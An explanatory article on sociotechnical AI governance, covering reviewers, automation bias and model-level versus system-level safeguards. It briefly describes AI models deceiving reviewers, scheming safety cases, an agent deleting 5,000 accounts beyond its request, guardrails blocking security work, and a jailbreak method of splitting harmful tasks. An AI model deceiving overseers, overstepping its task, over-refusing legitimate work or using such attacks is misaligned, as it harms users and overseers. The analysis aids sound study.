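# Sociotechnical governance of AI: how the people who review and act on model outputs shape the results

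## What does it mean to call an AI system sociotechnical?

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, rules and organisations through which it has its effects. Sociotechnical governance of AI means trying to make AI safe and useful by attending to the model, the staff who check its outputs, the procedures and incentives they work under, and the people who act on the results. Another approach puts most of the effort into the model itself, through training, testing and filters. Nearly everyone on either side accepts that both the model and its setting matter, but they disagree about how much each affects the outcome, and so about where a hospital or a regulator should spend its money and attention.

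### One recommendation, followed to the patient

In an invented but ordinary case, a clinic uses a generative AI model, a program that produces text in reply to a request, to draft treatment recommendations. A seventy-year-old woman comes in with an infection, and the model drafts a recommendation for a common antibiotic at the standard dose. But a blood test from last week shows that her kidneys work poorly. They will clear the drug slowly, so the standard dose is too high for her.

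The draft could have gone wrong in more than one place. The model may have had the test result and handled it badly, which is a problem for the developer, the company that built the model. Or the clinic's software may never have passed the result on, which is a problem for the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. A better model would do little to fix the second problem, though a very good one might have asked for the missing result.

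The draft now reaches a doctor. She is the reviewer, meaning a person who checks an output before it takes effect and can change or reject it. Whether she notices the dose depends partly on what she knows and partly on things other people decided, such as whether the screen shows the kidney result next to the draft, how many more drafts are waiting, and whether a rejection takes one click or a written explanation. She can also do harm by introducing an error into a draft that was right.

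If she signs, a pharmacist dispenses the drug and the patient takes it at home. Both are downstream users, people who act on a model's output whether or not anyone has reviewed it. The pharmacist might question the dose and call the clinic. The patient might follow the label exactly or forget half the tablets. The patient is also the affected person, the one who bears the consequences. In other settings, the affected person never sees the output, as with an unconscious patient or a defendant in court.

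Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The antibiotic example shows why. An error can disappear or a new one can enter at each handover, so a patient may be unharmed by a bad draft or take the wrong dose despite a good one.

### From coal faces to courtrooms

The word "socio-technical" comes from research on British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research body in London, was looking for ways to raise productivity in the recently nationalised industry. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that output was not keeping pace with mechanisation and that miners were leaving for the factories. Ken Bamforth, a fellow of the institute and a former miner, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and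 reported on a seam where small groups of men swapped roles and shifts and managed themselves with very little supervision. Productivity there was high and accidents were few. Elsewhere in the same pit, where work was organised conventionally, Trist found all the industry's usual problems.

The conventional arrangement was the "longwall", a long coal face worked with machinery. It is the subject of Trist and Bamforth (1951), *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, the paper usually cited as the origin of the idea. Before mechanisation, small teams had worked close together and carried out every task as a unit. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, which summarises the paper in its episode *Sociotechnical Systems*, the longwall scattered the men over long distances and split them into shifts, breaking up the bonds that the older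 method had encouraged. The 1951 paper does not mention the successful seam. According to Trist, the regional coal board objected to any mention of the seam because it feared that other miners would expect the same freedom.

Fred Emery, a colleague of Trist's, later called this lesson "joint optimization". An organisation that improves only its machinery, or only its working arrangements, performs worse as a whole than it would if it improved both together.

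Nearly seventy years after the longwall paper, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to algorithms in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They criticized research on "fair" machine learning, in which a researcher typically treats a model as a box with inputs and outputs and then proves something about it. They argue that fairness is a property of courts and employers, so a tool used in a court cannot be fair on its own. They describe five "traps" that researchers fall into when they forget this.

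The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system over which a standard such as fairness is supposed to hold. In American courts, software estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing, and a judge then decides whether to release or detain the defendant. A vendor might promise that, at certain thresholds, racial disparity will stay below some figure, but this assumes that the judge follows the score. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that the tool recommends detaining 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. The judge follows it for one group, but in the other she also detains 8 of the 80 whom the tool would release. The detention rates are now 20% and 28%, although the tool hasn't changed.

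The portability trap is carrying a tool from the setting it was built for into one where its assumptions fail. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa, whose engineers had not considered how a village there would share a generator or pay for the current. The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for the full meaning of a contested idea. Journalists at ProPublica called COMPAS, a criminal risk score, unfair because its error rates differed between groups. Its makers answered that its accuracy was equal across groups, and there is no mathematical way to choose between these two definitions of fairness.

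The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people already there. When CT scanners arrived in two otherwise identical hospitals, radiologists and technicians drew them into an existing struggle over who could run the machine and who could interpret its results. The last trap, solutionism, is to assume that the answer must be a piece of technology. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, by Chen and Metcalf, describes a 2016 US law that required home-care aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, to log their visits in a tracking app. Much of an aide's work cannot be divided into tasks that an app can count, and the app made care worse.

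These arguments and case studies do not measure how often anyone falls into a trap or how much harm that does. Selbst and colleagues also propose a remedy more modest than their critique. They concede that nobody can model every person and institution around a tool without losing the benefits of abstraction, so they ask designers to draw the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, such as the risk score and the judge.

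### A word with several meanings

In 2024, Chen and Metcalf defined a sociotechnical perspective as "viewing society and technology together as one coherent system". They were writing for policymakers, who had begun to see the word "sociotechnical" in official documents, often without a definition. They present this perspective as a complement to technical analysis, in which engineers still test whether the code works but someone also examines what happens when people use it. For example, Duke University Hospital uses a machine learning program called Sepsis Watch to help staff identify sepsis. Its designers had thought hard about the authority of physicians, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of dealing with the program and interpreting its outputs, so the hospital needed to train them too. Chen and Metcalf conclude that, for policy, a developer's responsibility cannot end at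 deployment.

They wrongly trace the word to a large coal mine whose owner called in the Tavistock researchers to rescue a failing investment in machinery. Trist, who was there, describes a nationalised industry, government research funds, and a new way of working whose staffing plan the miners had proposed. The idea came at least as much from an arrangement that worked as from one that had failed.

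Academics have also come to use the word in different ways. *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance* (Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues, 2025) reports early results from a literature review whose search returned 1,525 articles. It finds that some authors use "sociotechnical" mainly to make a technical product look responsible or legally compliant. Others try to change how people build and deploy AI, for instance by involving users in the design. A more critical group uses the word to ask whose interests a system serves.

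Those habits can coexist, but writers disagree more deeply about whether the technology can be separated from its surroundings at all. Chen and Metcalf call the two inextricable. Johnson (2026) goes further in *Measuring the Machine*, arguing that models, people and institutions continually construct values together, and that evaluating a model helps to create what the evaluator observes. Trist's position was milder. He held that machinery follows the laws of nature and a work group follows those of human behaviour, and that the two remain distinct although each needs the other to get anything done. On his view, it is possible to change one while holding the other fixed. On the strongest reading of "inextricable", two hospitals can never really have the same model, and no experiment could separate the model's contribution from the staff's. Trist's view is less ambitious, but it yields testable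 predictions.

### In, on and over the loop

Human oversight means that people deliberately monitor an AI system and can intervene to reduce harm. Writers usually describe these people's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces an output and acts on it.

A person in the loop must approve each output or action before it takes effect, as the doctor does with the antibiotic. A person on the loop watches a system that acts without waiting for approval, and can stop it or reverse what it has done. If the clinic let its software renew routine prescriptions automatically while a nurse monitored the log, the nurse would be on the loop. A person over the loop decides which tasks the system may do, for which patients, and when to withdraw it, but does not review individual outputs.

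One hospital can have people in several of these positions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example from radiology in which a radiologist overrides inaccurate outputs, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across cases, and a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients. One person can hold more than one role, so a radiologist who uses the tool may also oversee it.

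*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a legal and philosophical analysis by Baum and Laux that treats the difference between being "in" and "on" the loop as one of kind, not degree. A person in the loop helps produce the output, while a person on the loop corrects the process from outside. If the doctor in the loop goes to lunch, no prescriptions go out, but if the nurse on the loop does, they all go out. Baum and Laux reserve "oversight" in its normative sense for the corrective position, which would mean that the doctor who signs every draft is helping to make the recommendations more than she is overseeing the system.

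*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the human in the loop as a common form of oversight and traces the phrase to several fields in which the human had different roles. In aviation the role was to prevent accidents, and in the debate over autonomous weapons it was to authorise a strike. In machine learning the human often just supplied labels or feedback for training. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) draws on European Union guidance and adds "human-in-command", the person with ultimate authority, which comes close to "over the loop". It assigns the in-the-loop position to high- and medium-risk uses and the on-the-loop position to low-risk ones.

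That assignment is harder to apply to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It calls for developers to build ways for an agent to pause and request a human decision, and for deployers to choose where it pauses based on how risky and how reversible each action is.

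Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, want the metaphor "human in the loop" used much less. They argue that it suggests safety while hiding what the human does and what results, much as "greenwashing" makes a polluter look better than it is. They have a point, because we can know who in the loop has the power to stop an output without knowing whether that person has the time, knowledge or inclination to use it.

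### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

The best-known way for a reviewer to fail is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong output. For example, a doctor signs the standard antibiotic dose in the machine's draft even though the kidney result in front of her shows that it is wrong for the patient. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. If the patient also takes a heart drug that reacts badly with the antibiotic and the draft doesn't mention it, a doctor who would have checked for interactions on her own may not think to do so. How often people make these errors varies with the task and has to be measured in experiments.

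Trusting the model less is not a solution by itself. A doctor who rejected every draft would never make an automation-bias error, but she would also lose all the good recommendations. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. This is hard because the reviewer must tell the two apart, sometimes on questions where the model draws on more information than she has.

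### A claim that could be false

One version of the sociotechnical view is that changing the people and procedures around a model, while keeping the model fixed, changes the outcome by an amount that matters. This claim could turn out to be wrong, whereas the looser claim that people matter is hard to disagree with.

Suppose two clinics use the same model. One gives its doctors time and a screen that shows the relevant test results, while the other gives them only a queue of cases and a button to approve each one. If patients at both clinics received wrong doses about equally often, the sociotechnical claim would be false for that use. The claim would also be weak if the difference were real but tiny compared with what either clinic could gain by switching to a better model. There is a serious argument for focusing on models instead, because better models leave fewer errors for reviewers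 to catch. A model-level control, meaning a safeguard built into the model or the software around it, also reaches every clinic at once, while each clinic has to build good procedures for itself. Such controls have limits too, and how the two approaches compare is an empirical question.

The claim that people shape an AI system's results can hold whether they make those results better or worse. A reviewer who spoils more good drafts than she repairs bad ones still changes the outcome a great deal. Evidence of such reviewing would support the claim, but it would also count against requiring human review.

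A study of coal mining offers a precedent for testing how the organization of work affects a technical system's results. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the first face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own pay and usually a single task. The cuttermen were paid by the yard and were not much concerned about leaving coal for the next man to dig out. On the second face, 41 men shared one pay packet equally and rotated through tasks and shifts under their own system. Because the coal was thicker on one face and the haulage worse on the other, the researchers measured each against its own estimated potential. With full allowance for the haulage, the first face reached 78% of its potential and the second 95%. Absence was 20% of shifts on the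 first face and 8.2% on the second.

This comparison covered one face of each kind, and the researchers claim to have established only the direction of the effect, not its size. They expected the best conventional faces to beat the weaker shared ones. The result also calls for caution because pay changed along with the organisation of the work, and the men on the shared face had chosen their own team. A second comparison addresses some of these problems by setting the same shared face beside an adjacent one with the same machinery and pay agreement, where the team was also self-selected but the men tended to stick to one task and one place. The face with freer rotation still extracted more of the available coal, month after month, but the gap was only 2 to 3 percentage points.

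## What can safeguards inside the model do, and where do they stop?

A developer can try to make a model safer before anyone sees an output by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or running filters that scan inputs and outputs. All of these count as model-level controls here, although some writers use "model" only for the trained program. People have argued since at least 2024 over how much such controls can achieve, and much of the argument depends on which harms they have in mind.

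The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews the main methods using evidence up to the end of 2025. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they rate highly. One side effect is flattery, because people tend to rate it well. In adversarial training, developers collect attacks that got past a model's refusals and train the model to handle them. They need an example of each kind of attack first, so anyone with a new kind has a head start. One project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Some attacks are simple, such as splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and asking for each in a separate conversation.

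Filtering the training data seems more robust. According to Bengio and colleagues, it can be ten times as effective as later defences at stopping someone from retraining a model for harmful purposes. But it works better for whole fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and it may remove useful abilities along with dangerous ones.

### The same email from a marketer and a fraudster

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think a large problem would remain even if developers fixed all of this and a model always refused what its developer wanted it to refuse. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on how and where someone uses it, and the model doesn't have that information.

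Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster uses email to trick people into handing over passwords or money. For example, an email might tell a company's staff that registration for a trade fair closes on Friday and ask them to confirm their places through a link. A marketer might request this email to increase attendance, while a fraudster might request it to lead staff to a copy of the booking page that records their passwords. The two requests can be identical, and so can the resulting emails. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has not been shown.

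When a fraudster and a marketer each ask for an email with a deadline and a link, the model can either write both, which helps the fraudster, or refuse both, which fails the marketer and anyone else who wants such an email. Better training won't help, because the text doesn't show what is behind the link. But an email scanner can follow the link, and a blacklist can block the page once somebody has identified it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model, where attackers use its outputs. They add that a company hosting a model can review the hundreds of requests an account has made, and that an analyst can learn far more from these than from any single request.

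The title is broader than the essay's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents or bias. They set aside harm from relying on wrong medical or legal advice, and say that studying models does make sense for that kind of harm. The argument therefore barely covers the clinic's wrong antibiotic dose, where nobody meant any harm.

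Narayanan and Kapoor also allow some exceptions within misuse, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images too, until a reader pointed out that a model doesn't know whether the person depicted has consented. They agreed that this makes the case just like phishing, but added that many developers refuse to generate any nude images, and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff, while refusing all emails would be hard to justify. I think this concession weakens the claim in their title more than they admit. A model that can't tell good uses from bad can still refuse all of them, and whether it should depends on the value of the good uses it would block.

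### When refusing everyone is worth it

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or setting around it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

Some made-up numbers show where his position is strongest. Suppose a model receives 1,000 identical requests for the trade-fair email, one of them from a fraudster who will do £300 of damage. If each of the other emails is worth £1 to the person who asked, refusing everyone costs £999 and prevents at most £300 of harm. Now suppose it receives a million identical requests for help with one step in growing a dangerous pathogen, one of them from a person who will use the answer to start an outbreak costing £10 billion. Refusing everyone is worth it unless the answers to the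 other requests are worth more than about £10,000 each.

This assumes that the refusal works. In general, refusing everyone pays when

m × r × H > (1 − m) × B

where m is the share of requests that are malicious, H is the harm that each of those leads to, r is the chance that a refusal really prevents the harm, and B is the value of an honest answer. With phishing, H is modest and r is low, since a fraudster can write his own email. When one output could enable a catastrophe, H is so large that a small m and a small r may be enough.

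Much of the disagreement about biological weapons is about r. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were getting materials and culturing cells without dying in the process. That argument has weakened. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to a novice. Nobody knows how much the practical obstacles still hold people back.

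Another reason to act on the model here is that human review depends on someone between the output and the harm who wants to prevent that harm, such as a patient's doctor. When the user is the attacker, the only person reading the output means to misuse it. Victims may get a chance to stop the attack later, as they often do with phishing. With a pathogen, a DNA supplier might notice a suspicious order, but if it doesn't, the remaining defences are measures like quarantine and stockpiled vaccines.

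*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) argues for hard limits on what a model can do, even when users try to get around them. It recommends combining limits in the training data, the trained model and the filters around it, because each can fail in a different way.

The danger could also come from the model itself. In the comments on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, one reader asked what happens if a model does something malicious that no user requested. Another pointed out that a model's properties may be a source of danger even if they are not enough to ensure safety. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, urge policymakers to consider such loss of control as well as misuse when they think about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find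 and exploit serious software flaws. A model that deceived people would be a particular problem for the sociotechnical view, because it could hide its errors from the reviewer who is supposed to catch them.

One answer is to confine the model. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a hypothetical system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However clever the model inside, it can do nothing else, and the engineer who built the system deserves the credit for that. On his blog Educated Guesswork, Eric Rescorla describes a similar approach as current best practice for AI agents, which is to assume that the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. This is good advice, but people want agents that can do many things, and restrictions that prevent damage also prevent some of that work.

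### A repair that reaches every user

Improving the model helps even when nobody intends harm. When a company hosts a model on its own servers and corrects a fault, all its users get the correction at once. Suppose 1,000 clinics each ask for 100 antibiotic drafts a day, and a new version of the model cuts the share of wrong drafts from 4% to 2%. That removes 2,000 wrong drafts a day, even before any clinic trains its doctors or redesigns its screens. The lower error rate also changes the value of a reviewer's time, which a later section discusses.

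Deployers save a lot when a developer does the work they have in common once. One commenter on AI Snake Oil worried that if safety depends on the application, nobody can use an off-the-shelf model, and every application will need its own at a cost of about a hundred million dollars. But applications don't each need their own model, because a deployer can put its own limits around a shared one.

The advantage shrinks with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't make users install a correction, and users can often remove the safeguards. Even with a hosted model, a new fault would reach all 1,000 clinics as quickly as a correction.

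### Joining the two levels

Engineers in older industries have long had to work out how a part that passes its own tests will behave in a larger system. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) try to connect that tradition with newer work on general-purpose models. They use "upstream safety" for what a developer does without a specific use in mind, such as testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Downstream safety means assessing a system in the setting where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot needs different precautions in a care home, where it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, than in a factory, where maintenance staff must be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

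Downstream engineers begin with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, and look for faults that might cause it. One established method uses prompts such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". For the antibiotic drafts, these might suggest a missing warning about another drug, a prescription for someone who needs none, too high a dose, and the wrong medicine. McDermid and colleagues hope that developers' tests could identify general ways a model goes wrong, which deployers could then translate into hazards like these.

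They are also wary of using one AI to guard another. Two models trained on the same data will probably share limitations, so a clinic that bought a second model to check the first might find that both missed the same wrong doses, which engineers call a common mode failure.

So far this is a research programme, not a method that a hospital could adopt. McDermid and colleagues don't carry the analysis through for a real application, and they admit that analysing a part without knowing its use has proved difficult even for an electric motor. They note that some industries aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours, whereas attacks on AI safeguards have succeeded tens of percent of the time. The comparison is striking but rough, because the first figure is a rate per hour and the second is a rate per attack. They also concede that what counts as acceptable depends on the use.

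An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University starts with the harm and traces it back to its causes. Its authors say they want to structure the dispute over model-centred governance, not settle it, though they find many of the criticisms compelling. They object that each company reduces the hazards in its own component while nobody checks whether fewer people get hurt. They compare this to the response to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. Attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the disaster.

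They test their approach on image-based sexual abuse, the making or sharing of intimate images of real people without consent. Real images of this kind can end up in training data. The firm that compiles the data is probably best placed to remove them, with help from organisations that victims trust and that keep databases of reported images. A model can also produce a fake intimate image of a real woman. The output itself is the harm, so the developer has to act, although outsiders may be better at defining what counts as abuse. Neither measure stops a man from posting a real photograph of his former partner. That requires laws such as the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which targets people who knowingly publish such images and makes platforms remove them when a victim reports them.

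The Knight First Amendment Institute essay asks, for each task, who has the expertise, practical capacity and independence to do it, and a claim to represent the people affected. This seems to me more useful than asking whether safety is a property of anything. The evidence is thin, though, because the essay describes company promises and new laws but gives no figures on whether they have reduced abuse.

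Joshua Kroll, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, is more interested in how organisations behave after they have bought a system. In *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase*, he compares technical safeguards to smoke detectors, which are useful only if the building also has an evacuation plan and a way to put out fires. A buyer can't add safety to a list of requirements and test for it, just as no test can prove that software has no vulnerabilities. An organisation needs a permanent programme with staff, training and maintenance. If software ranks women's CVs below men's because it predicts promotion and the company promotes fewer women, raising the women's scores would not change how the company promotes people.

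In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's performance), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) extend the argument with lessons from past disasters. They argue that tests of a model are necessary but cannot establish safety, because a system can fail even when every part does what its designers specified. One of their AI examples is a model that helped decide which American patients should get extra care. It used medical costs as a stand-in for illness, but Black patients spent less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

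That example supports both sides. A test of how well the model predicted costs would have missed the problem, and spotting it took some knowledge of who gets medical care in the United States. Yet an obvious remedy is to change the model so that it predicts something closer to illness. Kroll and colleagues also refuse to discuss risks from hypothetical future inventions, arguing that these draw attention away from real systems. They therefore offer little to a developer who has to decide, before release, what to do about a model that might help someone make a weapon.

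### Does anyone think the model is enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor called the belief that safety is a property of models "pervasive", and so obvious to its holders that they rarely state it. Outright defenders are hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the leading developers' industry body, covers measures in the model and in the system around it. It leaves out company governance and safety culture only because they are beyond its scope. Bengio and colleagues write that risks arise from a model's interactions with people and institutions as well as from the model, and they devote a section to society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

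The critics still see some value in model-level controls. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to behave well is useful. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) endorses the engineer Nancy Leveson's view that safety emerges only from a whole system, but it also grants that keeping a model away from dangerous tools can lower the risk.

Developers' actions also support this. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to a few major technology companies, as IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes. Like the marketer and the fraudster, a defender and a criminal looking for the same software flaw may send the same request. Anthropic dealt with this by choosing who could use the model. In June it released a related model, Fable, to the public with guardrails. Writers at SANS, a security training organisation, tried it for cybersecurity work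 and "rapidly hit a wall". This is one team's experience, not a measured rate of wrongful refusals, but it is what one would expect when a safeguard can't tell defenders from attackers.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases and heavy guardrails could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and divert money and attention from repairing the weak infrastructure that makes cyberattacks so dangerous.

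The remaining disagreement is about emphasis, and the critics have some evidence. Google DeepMind produced a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that one of its models was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers lacked an adequate description of the system in which the model would run. They had to write one themselves, because what a model can do inside a company depends on its tools and on what the staff can see. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a similar emphasis in government, where the British and American AI institutes' joint tests of two leading models relied mainly on standard industry benchmarks. So people who accept the wider view in principle can still test mostly the model, perhaps because it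 is the easiest part to test.

### Which level can reach which harm

A workable rule is to act at the earliest point where someone has enough information to tell a harmful output from a harmless one. The exception is a harm so severe that refusing everyone is justified even without that information.

| What reveals the harm | Where to act | Example | Where this stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output itself, or a danger grave enough to justify refusing everyone | Training data, safety training and filters | A sexual image of a child; a key step in making a pathogen | New attacks get past refusals, and users can strip safeguards from downloaded models |
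| Who is asking, or a pattern across many requests | The developer's access rules and account monitoring | A search for exploitable software flaws | Honest users lose access, and nobody monitors a model on a private computer |
| The facts of the particular case | The deployer's software, permissions and reviewers | A standard antibiotic dose for a patient with poor kidneys | Reviewers miss errors or spoil correct drafts |
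| What someone does with the output afterwards | Email scanners, platforms, suppliers and the law | The trade-fair email with a fraudulent link | Help may come too late if the harm is fast or permanent |

Some harms belong in more than one row, especially those involving AI agents. *AI Safety* (2026) separates failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the permissions, infrastructure and oversight through which it acts. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer database, and the agent misreads the request and deletes 5,000 live accounts. A better model might have understood the request. But the company had also let the agent delete records without a backup, a setting it could have changed the same day with the model it had.

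## How well do people catch a model's errors?

A doctor who reviews antibiotic drafts can approve a wrong draft or wrongly change a correct one, so measuring her accuracy takes two numbers. The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer detects and corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes or rejects. Suppose 40 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. If the doctor fixes 30 of those and wrongly changes 48 of the 960 correct ones, d is 75% and f is 5%.

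Many studies report only how often reviewers reject wrong outputs, only how often they reject correct ones, or a single accuracy figure that combines the two. That makes it hard to tell a skilled reviewer from one who rejects a lot.

### Catching more by rejecting more

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for jobs such as spotting aircraft on radar, treats the two rates together. Imagine that the doctor forms an impression of how wrong each draft looks and that this impression has a score. Right drafts score 0 on average and wrong ones score higher, by a distance s. Both kinds vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some right drafts look worse than some wrong ones. She rejects every draft that scores above a threshold c. Then

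f = 1 − Φ(c) and d = 1 − Φ(c − s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. (Psychologists usually write s as d′, which has nothing to do with the catch rate.) If s is 1.5, moving the threshold gives these results:

| Threshold c | Wrong drafts caught (d) | Right drafts rejected (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 0 | 93% | 50% |

The doctor in the bottom row knows no more about antibiotics than the doctor in the top row, but she catches nearly twice as many errors because she rejects the model's outputs more readily.

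To catch more errors without rejecting more right drafts, she needs wrong drafts to look more different from right ones. If showing the kidney result beside the dose on the screen raises s to 2.5, she can keep her threshold at 1.5 and catch 84% of the errors while still rejecting only 7% of the right drafts.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions by hand, which let them choose the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

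Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The workers who had to type rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as evidence that people correct an AI less when correcting takes effort. That is true, but the same workers also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The extra typing seems mostly to have changed how sure workers had to be before they rejected a suggestion.

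Attitudes had a similar effect. Workers who disliked AI and automation caught more errors than enthusiasts did, but they also rejected more right suggestions. They were more accurate overall, which Beck and colleagues present as an advantage of scepticism. But more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favours people who reject more. In a made-up example, a sceptic rejects 70% of wrong suggestions and 35% of right ones, while an enthusiast rejects 55% and 25%. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic judges 68% of all suggestions correctly and the enthusiast 64%. If only one in twenty is wrong, the sceptic judges 65% correctly and the enthusiast 74%.

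The workers' catch rate also depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. For one table, only 21% of workers accepted a correct suggestion, which took some knowledge of how companies account for purchased electricity to recognise as correct. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been doing their best at a task they didn't fully understand.

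### Why rare errors slip through

Errors are much rarer in most real uses than in that experiment, and rarity alone makes them harder to catch. A reviewer who wants to do as little damage as possible should set her threshold at

c = s/2 + ln[(1 − p) / (pK)] / s

where p is the error rate, the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, and K is how many times worse it is to miss an error than to spoil a good output. When p falls, the threshold goes up. With s at 1.5 and both mistakes equally bad, the best threshold catches 77% of errors if half the drafts are wrong, 24% if a tenth are wrong, and about 1% if a hundredth are wrong. So a reviewer can miss nearly every error without being lazy or biased, if all she is trying to do is make the fewest mistakes. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a spoiled draft, she should catch 38% of the errors at p = 1%, and accept that she will reject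 3.5% of the right drafts.

Doctors don't calculate this, but experience pushes them the same way. Suppose a doctor keeps her threshold at 0.75 with a model that is wrong once in a hundred drafts. In 1,000 drafts, she rejects about 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 224 of the 990 right ones. The model was right in nearly all the drafts she rejected, so she will probably learn to object less.

She may also stop looking carefully. This is worse than raising her threshold, which at least spares some good drafts, because inattention makes right and wrong drafts harder to tell apart. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a model can therefore reduce the share of its errors that reviewers catch, although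 there are also fewer errors to catch.

It is less clear how quickly people become complacent or suspicious. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all correct for some workers and all incorrect for others, and this had no noticeable effect on how the workers treated the next seven. Three suggestions may be too few to have either effect.

### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when a model that people have reason to trust starts to fail. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The instructions said that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier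 tests.

The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The researchers edited the AI's recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone badly wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58% of the AI's errors there. With only two possible answers, guessing at random would have scored 50%. In the middle blocks they were more accurate than the AI, so they were catching some of its errors, but they were less accurate than people who had not yet seen its advice.

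That comparison was possible because half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think for themselves. Someone who has already reached a view is expected to treat the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence. These participants' first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. But after they saw the advice, their accuracy in the last block was 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The experiment gives no sign that cognitive forcing helped, but it is only weak evidence of harm, because each group had 24 people and scores varied widely.

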